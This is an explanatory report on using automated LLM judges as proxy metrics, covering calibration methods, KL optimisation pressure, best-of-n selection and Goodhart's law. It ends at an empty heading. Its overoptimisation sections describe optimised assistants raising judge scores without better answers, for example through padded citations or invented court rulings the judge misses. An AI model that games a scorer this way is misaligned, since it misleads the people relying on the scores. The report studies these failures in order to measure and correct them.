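# Proxy metrics: calibrating the score and changing the optimisation pressure

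## What is a proxy metric, and what are the two ways of repairing one?

A proxy metric is a quantity people measure in place of something they care about more but can observe only slowly or at great expense. Exam marks stand in for learning, and a hospital's average length of stay for how well it treats patients. In artificial intelligence, a very common proxy is the score from an automated judge, a language model that reads a question and an answer and scores the answer in place of a human expert.

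Suppose a firm runs an assistant that answers customers' tax questions. A tax adviser could mark every answer, but advisers are expensive and the assistant writes thousands of answers a day. So the firm has a judge model mark the answers from 0 to 100, asks the adviser to mark a few hundred of the same answers, and finds that the two sets of marks rise and fall together. Whether that is enough to justify relying on the judge's marks depends on how the firm plans to use them. If the marks are misleading, the firm can correct how it interprets them or change how they influence what the assistant writes.

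### The terms

The judge's mark is the *proxy score*, S. The *outcome*, Y, is the quantity that matters, here how well an answer serves the customer. The adviser's marks are *oracle labels*, which are costly and possibly imperfect measurements that a study treats as the outcome. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used the language model GPT-5 as their oracle, at 16 times the price of the judge, so their benchmark treats another model's opinion as the truth. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. Each label is one user's vote, and Han and Kim warn that agreement with the voters shows that a judge has similar preferences, but doesn't make its verdicts correct.

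A *policy* is a rule or model that produces outputs for given inputs. The tax assistant is a policy, and the same assistant with a different system prompt is another. The *reference policy* is the policy before any optimisation.

Two further terms come from *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The *audit distribution* is the mix of inputs and outputs used to check or calibrate a score. The *policy-induced distribution* is the mix that arises after optimisation, when questions still come from the usual stream but answers come from the optimised policy. In the example, the adviser marked answers by last month's assistant. If the firm trains the assistant on the judge's marks, the new assistant will write kinds of answers that the adviser may never have marked. A relation between S and Y *transports* if it was learned on one distribution and stays correct on another.

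### Three uses of one score

The least ambitious use of a proxy metric is to report a level, such as "our answers are worth 72 out of 100 on average." This requires the errors in the score to cancel out across the answers of the policy being scored, which rarely happens with raw judge marks. In the benchmark that Landesberg and Narayan built from 4,961 Arena prompts, 95% confidence intervals around raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Correcting the scores against oracle labels from a base policy fixed this for three other policies, but not for a fourth that was designed to be unhelpful, whose true average was 0.31 below the corrected estimate.

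An accurate level for one system does not settle whether it beats another, because the score's error may differ between the two. If the judge overmarks long answers and only the new version of the tax assistant is long-winded, the new version wins undeservedly. Accurate levels for both would give the right order. A score with the wrong level can also rank systems well. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, rescored the same texts from twelve systems with other judges, and stricter judges lowered the scores but kept the systems in the same order. This shows only that the judges agreed on the order, and all of them could share a mistake.

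Han and Kim gave five judge models 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine systems and compared the judges' verdicts with human votes. Agreement with the individual votes was poor for all five, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement with the human ranking of the systems varied far more between judges. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, ran from 0.17 to 0.89. Assuming no ties, these values mean that the best judges put about two of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order and the worst about fifteen. One of the two best, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of only 0.30. Disagreements on single items can average out over many comparisons, but whether they do has to be checked separately.

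How much a good rank correlation means depends on which systems were compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which examines automated judges of search engines, notes that a high correlation is easier to reach with many systems of varied quality. The tax firm is more likely to compare two versions of one assistant.

The most demanding use of a score is to choose outputs or train the policy that writes them. A score that ranks systems correctly over thousands of questions may still fail to pick the better of two answers to one question, because its errors can't average out over a single choice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this gap on 5,000 Arena prompts with four candidate answers each. Over all answers, the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at r = 0.47. Most of the variation in both, 74% for the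 judge and 81% for the labels, was between prompts, because some questions get better answers than others regardless of who writes them. Within a prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. Picking the answer the judge scored highest gained 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Ties caused much of the damage. The judge used only about twenty distinct marks, and two answers to the same question got the same mark in about two thirds of pairs. Landesberg gives an example that also applies to the tax firm. Four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same high mark, so the firm picks at random and gets 0.74 on average instead of 0.90. Yet the judge was roughly right about the level of quality, and its marks could still correlate well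 with the adviser's over many questions.

Training on a score requires still more evidence. Landesberg's test covers a fixed judge that makes one choice among answers from fixed policies. Passing it shows that the score works on the answers those policies already write, but not that it will keep working once training changes the answers.

### Optimisation pressure

How far the answers change depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a procedure selects or trains outputs for a high score. Researchers usually express it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. For each output sampled from the new policy, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many outputs. It is zero when the policies are identical,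 and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*. The assistant drafts n answers to one question, the judge marks them, and the customer gets the one with the highest mark. No training takes place, but the answers that customers receive now come from a new policy, and a larger n means more pressure. The standard formula for its distance from the reference policy is

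KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.40 nats at n = 10. The derivation is short. Replace each answer's score by its rank u among the answers that the reference policy might have given, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draft u is uniform, with density 1. For the best of n drafts the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over that density is the formula.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this value is in general only an upper bound, although several papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n grows, selection can at most return the better output every time, and that policy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The table compares the bound from the formula with the exact value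 for this two-output model, both calculated for this report.

| n | Formula (nats) | Two-output model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The formula is nearly exact when scores do not tie and every output is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or 180δ at n = 10. An assistant that writes whole paragraphs almost never repeats itself, so δ is tiny. But if the judge has only twenty distinct marks, the true figure is lower than the formula gives, because picking at random among tied answers adds no pressure.

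The bound also depends on how the difference between the two policies is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same KL bound, along with bounds for other divergences. Measuring the KL divergence from the reference policy to the new policy, instead of the reverse, changes the bound to n − 1 − log n, which is 6.70 nats at n = 10.

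The other standard method is *KL-penalised training*. Here the firm adjusts the assistant itself so that it earns high marks, and charges it for moving away from the reference policy. For a question x and an answer y, the objective is to maximise

E[S(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy, the expectation runs over answers from π, and β sets the price of moving. In many systems S comes from a *reward model*, a model trained on preferences or labels whose score serves as the training objective. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

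π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(S(x, y)/β)

The new policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. If the old policy gave two answers equally often, and they score 0.9 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, then at β = 0.1 the new policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other (e²). At β = 0.02 it does so about 22,000 times as often (e¹⁰). A small β therefore means strong pressure, and at that strength a judge's error of 0.2 on one answer matters as much as a real difference of 0.2. An answer that had zero probability under the old policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

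A developer can also fix a KL budget K in advance and maximise the score within it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat K as the limit on optimisation pressure. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and no policy with budget K can improve on the reference by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-10, which uses 1.40 nats, that ceiling is 1.67σ, and a perfect judge choosing the best of ten answers would gain about 1.54σ. When the score is learned from M preference comparisons, the amount of data also limits the achievable gain, which grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

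KL works well as a measure within one method, but it is a poor guide for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and pointed out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the score. Their paper is mainly about *overoptimisation*, the regime in which the pressure has gone too far and the outcome falls while the proxy score still rises.

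Goodhart's law holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

### Calibration and shaping

*Calibration* replaces the score S with an estimate of the expected outcome given S. From the oracle labels the firm estimates, by one of several regression methods, the function

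f(s) = E[Y | S = s]

and then uses f(S) wherever it used S. If the adviser gave an average of 55 to the answers that the judge marked 80, an 80 now counts as 55. The estimate can take in other facts about the question or the answer, such as its length, and Landesberg and Narayan write this version as f(S, X) ≈ E[Y | S, X]. The expectation always belongs to some distribution, in practice the audit distribution, so the firm learns what an 80 meant among the answers that the adviser read. (In machine learning "calibration" often refers to a model's confidence in its own answers, which is a separate subject.)

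*Shaping* changes which outputs the policy produces. The firm might draft four answers instead of ten, raise β, subtract points for length, or restrict the assistant to answers that cite a statute. These steps change the search strength, the penalty, the objective and the available actions, respectively. The term is therefore broader here than "reward shaping" in reinforcement learning, which only adds terms to the reward. Shaping does not always improve the outcome. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a length penalty, its answers became shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

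While the policy is held fixed, the average outcome of the tax assistant's answers is a fixed number, though possibly nobody knows it. Calibration gives the firm a better estimate of that number without changing any of the answers. Shaping changes the answers and so raises or lowers the average, whether or not the firm can estimate it.

The two repairs can overlap, because a recalibrated score may become the objective. Suppose the adviser's marks show that the judge overrates long answers, and the firm builds a correction for length into f. As long as the firm uses f only in the monthly report, this is calibration. Once the firm uses f to pick among drafts, or replaces S with f in the training objective, the correction can also change what the assistant writes, and f must then be accurate for answers the adviser did not mark.

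## How is a measured score calibrated to the true outcome?

The tax firm has a few hundred answers that both the judge and the adviser have marked, and thousands more that only the judge has marked. Several methods can apply what the small set shows to the large one, and they differ mainly in what they assume stays the same between the two sets.

### Isotonic regression

A modest assumption about a judge is that a higher mark never means a worse answer on average. *Isotonic regression* needs little more than this. Among all functions f that never decrease, it finds the one closest to the oracle labels, meaning the one that minimises

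Σ (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))²

over the labelled answers. The usual algorithm sorts these answers by score and works upwards. Wherever a higher score has a lower average label than the score below it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives both their common average, until no drops remain. Suppose the judge marked four answers 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the adviser gave the same answers 40, 58, 52 and 75. The fall from 58 to 52 breaks the rule, so both become 55. A judge's mark of 60 now counts as 40, a 70 or an 80 as 55, and a 90 as 75. Merging never changes the total, so the average calibrated score on the labelled answers equals the adviser's average exactly (56.25 here).

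Outside the range of labelled scores, there is no data to fit the map, so it stays flat. If a new assistant earned marks of 95, the firm would count them as 75, though their true value might be higher or lower. When more than 5% of a policy's scores fall outside the labelled range, Landesberg and Narayan treat this as a warning sign and decline to report a level.

A map from the score alone also cannot correct a bias that depends on something else, such as length. To correct for length, Landesberg and Narayan first fit a smooth curve that predicts the label from the judge's score and the length of the answer, then rank the answers by that prediction and run isotonic regression on the ranks. In their benchmark, adding length raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, but also slightly increased the average error in the estimated levels, from 0.022 to 0.026.

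### The surrogate index

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the *surrogate index* in 2019 as a way to estimate the long-term effect of a treatment from short-term measurements. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, set out how it works. Researchers have historical data in which they can see background facts X, short-term measurements S and the long-term outcome Y. They also have an experiment in which they assign a treatment T and observe S, but cannot wait for Y. From the historical data they estimate

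h(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

and in the experiment they compare the average of h(X, S) between the people who received the treatment and those who did not. When the treatment is assigned at random, the effect on Y is

E[h(X, S) | T = 1] − E[h(X, S) | T = 0].

For the tax firm, the treatment is the new version of the assistant, S is the judge's mark and X describes the question. Three assumptions have to hold. *Ignorability* means that, among questions with the same X, which version answers is unrelated to how well either version's answer would turn out. The firm can ensure this by assigning questions to versions at random. *Surrogacy*, which goes back to the statistician Ross Prentice, means that once the firm knows X and S, knowing which version wrote the answer doesn't help it predict Y. *Comparability* means that the relation between Y and the pair (X, S) is the same in the historical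 data as in the experiment.

Random assignment doesn't help ensure surrogacy. If the new assistant invents court rulings and the judge doesn't look them up, its answer can get the same mark as another answer to the same question despite being much worse. Margueritte and colleagues note that surrogacy is more plausible when S contains several relevant measurements, though it still needs an argument specific to the problem.

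Leaving X out causes a different error. Easy questions tend to get good answers and high marks, so a map from marks to outcomes learned across many questions partly reflects differences in difficulty. The same effect made the judge in Landesberg's test look better across prompts than within one. If a new assistant gets higher marks on the same questions, a map without X can overestimate the improvement in outcomes. In the worst case, a treatment raises S but lowers Y, even though S and Y are positively correlated. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

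*Causal Judge Evaluation* adapts this index as f(S, X). In the original scheme, X is fixed before the treatment, but the length of an answer depends on the assistant that writes it, so strictly speaking length is a second surrogate. Landesberg and Narayan also replace surrogacy with the weaker condition that Y − f(S, X) must average zero under the new policy, which a firm can check with a few labels.

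### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Many judges give only a pass or a fail. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with screening tests, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two error rates. The *sensitivity* q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the *specificity* q₀ is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge's pass rate is

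p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

Suppose the firm's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and passes 60% of answers. The true share of good answers is then 0.30/0.65, or 46%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 462 are good and the judge passes 438 of them, but it also passes 162 of the 538 bad ones.

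The correction assumes that the two error rates are the same for the labelled answers and the answers being scored, but the share of good answers can differ. This is an advantage over regression. Isotonic regression and the surrogate index estimate how likely an answer is to be good given its mark, which by Bayes' rule depends on the overall share of good answers. In the example, 73% of the passed answers are good. If the assistant improved until 80% of its answers were good, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 93% of the passed answers would be good. A firm still using 73% would badly underestimate the new assistant.

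Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this with 9,999 pairs of Arena answers. The first answer had won in about half of the pairs, but they deliberately calibrated on unbalanced samples. Their own method was off by −0.14 when the first answer had won only 30% of the calibration pairs, and by +0.14 when it had won 70%. The average bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.007 throughout.

Training can also change the judge's error rates, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the assistant's remaining bad answers become more convincing, so that the judge's specificity drops to 0.40, and the judge now passes 85% of answers. The true share of good answers is 0.25/0.35, or 71%, but the firm's old correction gives 0.55/0.65, or 85%. The firm would report an improvement of 38 percentage points, when the true improvement is 25.

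### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need to model the judge's errors. It averages the predictions over the many answers without labels, then adds the average amount by which the labels differ from the predictions on the m answers that have them:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Sⱼ))

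In the simplest version, f(S) is the judge's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The firm's judge passes 60% of answers, and on the labelled ones its pass rate is 14 points above the adviser's, so the estimate is 46%. The formula is right on average for any f fixed in advance, however bad the judge, because the second sum removes any bias in the first. It requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers being scored, so a firm that trains a new assistant needs new labels.

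The table shows what happens if the firm keeps its old calibration anyway. All figures were calculated for this report. In the middle column, the assistant has improved and the judge's error rates are unchanged. In the last column, the judge's specificity has fallen to 0.40.

| | At calibration | Better answers, same error rates | After training, lower specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 46% | 80% | 71% |
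| Judge's pass rate | 60% | 82% | 85% |
| Old Rogan–Gladen correction | 46% | 80% | 85% |
| Old regression of label on verdict | 46% | 61% | 63% |
| PPI with old labels | 46% | 68% | 71% |

Only the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the answers improve and the judge's error rates stay the same, but it is the least accurate method when those rates change. PPI with old labels is right in the last column by coincidence. The judge passes a larger share of the bad answers there, but there are fewer of them, and its pass rate happens to stay about 14 points above the true rate.

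### Precision from the same labels

When the firm has a random sample of labels from the current assistant, both PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction are valid in large samples, but they can differ in precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for pass/fail judges, the large-sample variance of PPI is never higher than that of Rogan–Gladen, and that the two are equal only for a perfect judge.

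They also derived the most precise estimator possible in this setting. It calibrates the judge by replacing each verdict with an estimate of E[Y | verdict], then adds the average residual, as PPI does. For pass/fail judges, a tuned version of PPI called PPI++ reaches the same precision. PPI++ starts from the average label and adjusts it by λ times the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 leaves the judge out. The best λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge adds little error to the estimate.

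For the tax firm, their variance formulas give 95% margins of error of about 6.6 percentage points for Rogan–Gladen, 4.7 for PPI and 4.3 for PPI++, assuming 300 labels, 10,000 further answers that only the judge has marked, and the original error rates. Averaging the adviser's 300 labels alone gives 5.6, so Rogan–Gladen is less precise here than not using the judge at all. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of good answers directly, and then divides by J, which magnifies every error.

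In simulations with 2,000 answers each, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when the judge was right 60% of the time. They then tested the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, each judged 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models, and the estimators used the human votes for a random 10% of these. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals around the raw judge's win rate never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

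These results are stronger evidence against Rogan–Gladen than for using a judge. Ten per cent of the data is 41 to 49 human votes, and those votes alone would give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the textbook formula. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and apparently added nothing to even this small number of votes.

The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (ICML 2026) describes the approach behind PPI as "often, though not always" the more reliable one for a given labelling budget. Rogan–Gladen is preferable in the case shown in the middle column of the table, because the firm has no labels from the new assistant and only the share of good answers has changed.

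### Sharing one calibration between models

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, but these can differ between the models being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined what happens when they differ but the same estimates are used for every model. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose known correct answers let him check every estimate against the truth.

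In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead of Qwen. The judge Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. The shared correction increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, well below the true difference. This happened because any mismatch between the error rates in the formula and the real ones enters the numerator, which the formula then divides by J. At J = 0.2, this multiplies the mismatch by five.

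Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with labels from each model correctly put Gemma ahead. It estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a shared correction, but a shared correction can also fail when the difference is small. In mathematics, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. The check also needs labels from every model, which reduces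 the saving from sharing a correction.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's method combines most of these ideas. It fits an isotonic map on labels from one base policy, optionally with length as a second input. It then applies the map to new answers from other policies and adds a PPI-style residual correction. It also uses a few labels from each new policy to test whether the map still holds.

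Five policies answered the benchmark's 4,961 Arena prompts. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the deliberately unhelpful policy, which gave poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5, rather than people, was the oracle, so the benchmark cannot detect a bias that the two OpenAI models share.

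In the largest sample, of about 5,000 prompts, the method put 99% of policy pairs in the right order with oracle labels for only 5% of the prompts. Averaged over all the sample sizes and label fractions that Landesberg and Narayan tried, accuracy was 94%, and the raw judge already reached 91% without calibration. The five policies make ten pairs, and four of these compare the deliberately bad policy with a normal one, which even a mediocre judge should get right. Calibration made a bigger difference to the estimated scores themselves, where it cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

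Scoring all five policies cost about $4, down from $55 with GPT-5 alone, because the 5% amounts to some 250 labels that all policies share. This excludes the labels for testing the map. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 of those per policy, so four new policies would need 200 to 800, which may well be more than the calibration used.

They also tried reweighting the base policy's old answers by how likely each new policy was to produce them, instead of using new answers. This ordered only 47% of the pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The base policy had rarely produced the kind of answer typical of the new policies, and the probabilities needed for the weights were unreliable.

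### Uncertainty in the calibration map

A confidence interval for the average calibrated score has to allow for two sources of error. The first is sampling error in the answers that the judge scored, which the firm can reduce cheaply by scoring more answers. The second is error in the map. If the 250 labelled answers happened to get labels that were 2 points too high, the map is too high as well, and scoring thousands more answers with it does not average out the error.

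In the benchmark, with 1,000 prompts and 5% of them labelled, the map contributed about 90% of the total variance. An interval that ignores this variance is less than a third as wide as it should be, and would contain the true value less than half the time even if the estimate were unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan measured how often 95% intervals contained the true value, but left out the unhelpful policy, for which the map was known to be wrong.

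| Method | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, map treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibrated scores, variance of the map added | 70–89% |
| Map refitted in every resample, residual correction added | 93–99% |

The last method is a *bootstrap*. It draws prompts at random with replacement from the original set, refits the map on the labels among them, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this up to 2,000 times. The spread of the estimates then reflects both sources of error. The residual correction is also needed because a map fitted to few labels can be biased, and widening the interval only partly compensates for that. For each labelled answer, the correction uses a map fitted without that answer. Otherwise the residuals would be too small, because the map would have been fitted to the same labels.

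### Testing whether the map transports

For a new policy π′, the error of the calibrated average is exactly the average residual:

E_π′[Y] − E_π′[f(S, X)] = E_π′[Y − f(S, X)]

To test the calibration on the new assistant, the firm draws a random sample of its answers and has the adviser mark them. It then subtracts each answer's calibrated score from the adviser's mark and checks whether the average difference is compatible with zero. If it is not, the firm can recalibrate with labelled answers from the new assistant or decline to report a level.

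Landesberg and Narayan ran this test on the four policies other than the base, using labels for 25% of the prompts and a stricter significance threshold to account for running four tests. Three policies passed. The unhelpful one failed, with an average residual of −0.31, but it still ranked last, so in this case only the level was wrong. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code and automatic tests supplied the true outcome. The average residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006).

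The unhelpful policy is easy to catch, but a subtler failure can pass because the sample is small. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, 50 labels estimate their average only to within about 0.06, and 200 labels to within about 0.03. A policy whose answers the map overrates by 0.04 on average would usually pass with 50 labels. A firm that wants to rule out errors of a given size should check the width of the interval around the average residual as well as whether the interval contains zero.

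Even with unlimited labels, an average residual of zero guarantees only that the overall average is right. Suppose the map underrates the assistant's answers to simple questions by 0.05 and overrates its answers about inheritance tax by 0.20. If one question in five is about inheritance tax, the errors cancel exactly and the test detects no problem, even though customers who ask about inheritance tax get much worse advice than the firm believes.

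Residuals also cancel in the pass/fail example above, though less obviously. If a firm corrected its judge by subtracting 14 points from the pass rate, the average residual after training would be almost zero and the firm's estimate of 71% would be correct, even though the share of bad answers the judge catches has fallen from 70% to 40%. The firm would discover this fall only by checking the residuals of passed and failed answers separately.

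Errors at the top of the score range are just as easy to miss. If 2% of answers get undeserved very high marks, and the map overrates each by 0.30, the average residual moves by only 0.006. The overrating hardly matters for a monthly average, but it matters a great deal to a firm that picks the highest-scoring of several drafts. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within each tenth of the score range and within subgroups. Each tenth and subgroup needs enough labels for its own test, and answers with extreme scores are rare in a random sample, so the firm would have to deliberately label more of them and weight the results accordingly.

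## Why does a score that tracks the outcome stop tracking it when optimised?

A trial that counts deaths can take years and need thousands of patients, so medical researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size. A drug changes that measurement much as training changes the marks a judge gives. In the late 1980s, researchers learned that a measurement can predict death and still mislead doctors about which drug to give.

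### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Researchers at the time often justified a surrogate by its correlation with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter criterion. By his definition, S is a surrogate for Y if a test for a difference between treatments in S is also a valid test for a difference in Y. In practice this comes down to two conditions. S must help to predict Y, and it must meet the surrogacy assumption of the surrogate index, under which the treatment T adds nothing once a doctor knows S:

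P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Prentice states the second condition for death rates over time, given the whole history of S.

The criterion applies to particular treatments, so no measurement is a good surrogate in general. Prentice notes that blood pressure may serve for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The criterion is also hard to meet, for example when researchers want to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The "advanced" category must be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women in it face the same risk whether or not they had screening.

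The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial became the standard example of a proxy that failed. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many premature beats, and certain drugs suppress these beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose arrhythmia the drugs had suppressed to receive either the active drug or a placebo. The proxy had therefore already responded to treatment in every patient they compared.

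In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of about ten months, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to prevent arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, but in the preliminary data 33 of 730 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, against 9 of 725 on placebo. A calibration map from premature beats to deaths, fitted to any number of untreated patients, would have predicted fewer deaths on the drugs.

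*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) identifies three ways this surrogate paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions to ask about any proposed surrogate.

One reason is that the treatment can cause harm directly, through a route that doesn't involve the surrogate. The arrhythmia trial appears to be an example, although the investigators could not identify the mechanism. The tax firm runs the same risk with invented court rulings, because the judge that does the scoring doesn't look them up.

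Another is confounding, where something else, such as an easy question, produces both the high score and the good outcome.

The remaining route is a failure of transitivity, in which the treatment improves the surrogate in some cases but the surrogate affects the outcome in different ones. Suppose three quarters of the firm's questions are routine, and a higher mark on them makes no difference to the customer. The other quarter are complicated, and each mark lost on them lowers quality for the customer by one point. A new assistant that gains 10 marks on routine questions and loses 4 on complicated ones raises the average mark by 6.5 but lowers average quality by 1 point.

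### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar classification for any metric under optimisation pressure. Calibration on existing data can repair some of their four mechanisms but not others.

*Regressional* Goodhart follows from noise. Suppose the judge's mark for an answer is its true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and average quality is 60. If the firm drafts ten answers and keeps the one with the highest mark, that mark averages 82 but the quality only 71, because choosing a high mark also means choosing a lucky error. Calibration repairs this. With these numbers

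E[Y | S = s] = 60 + ½(s − 60)

so the firm counts an 82 as a 71 and is right on average, provided that the drafts still come from the assistant it calibrated on and that it selects by mark alone. Regressional Goodhart makes the firm too optimistic, but the selected answers are still better than random ones.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pressure pushes the score into a range where its relation to the outcome is different. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example, based on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The true value of a state is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below zero. At the starting point, x = y = 3, the true value is 6. x can rise to 3.58 without lowering y, which brings the true value to 6.58. Raising x further requires lowering y. At x = 4 the true value is back to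 6, and at the proxy's maximum of 4.25, y is 0 and the true value is also 4.25.

If the data cover only the range where the proxy and the true value rise one for one, no regression on them can reveal that the relationship changes beyond that range. Calibrating on existing data therefore can't fix extremal Goodhart unless the data already include the extremes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising a proxy of this kind drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. Neth objects that this alone doesn't make optimisation harmful. Starting from x = y = 2, the same process raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. Whether it does harm depends on how good the starting point was and how low the neglected feature can go.

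With *causal* Goodhart, the correlation is real, but changing the score doesn't change the outcome. Suppose the judge gives marks for citing a statute. Good tax answers tend to cite one, because an assistant that has found the right rule can name it. If training teaches the assistant to add citations to the answers it would have written anyway, the marks go up and the advice stays the same. Calibration estimates E[Y | S = s] from answers whose citations nobody had tampered with. The firm needs E[Y | do(S = s)], where "do" means that someone intervenes to set the score. It can estimate this from existing data if it has also recorded the common cause (here, whether the assistant found the right rule) and includes it in X. Otherwise it needs labels for answers written after the training.

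*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone else exploits the score for their own goals. If the firm pays freelancers for template answers according to the judge's marks, the freelancers will learn which phrases raise those marks. The firm's existing labels predate that behaviour, so calibrating on them doesn't help. Recalibrating on fresh labels helps until the freelancers work out the new scoring rule.

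### Small average errors and bad policies

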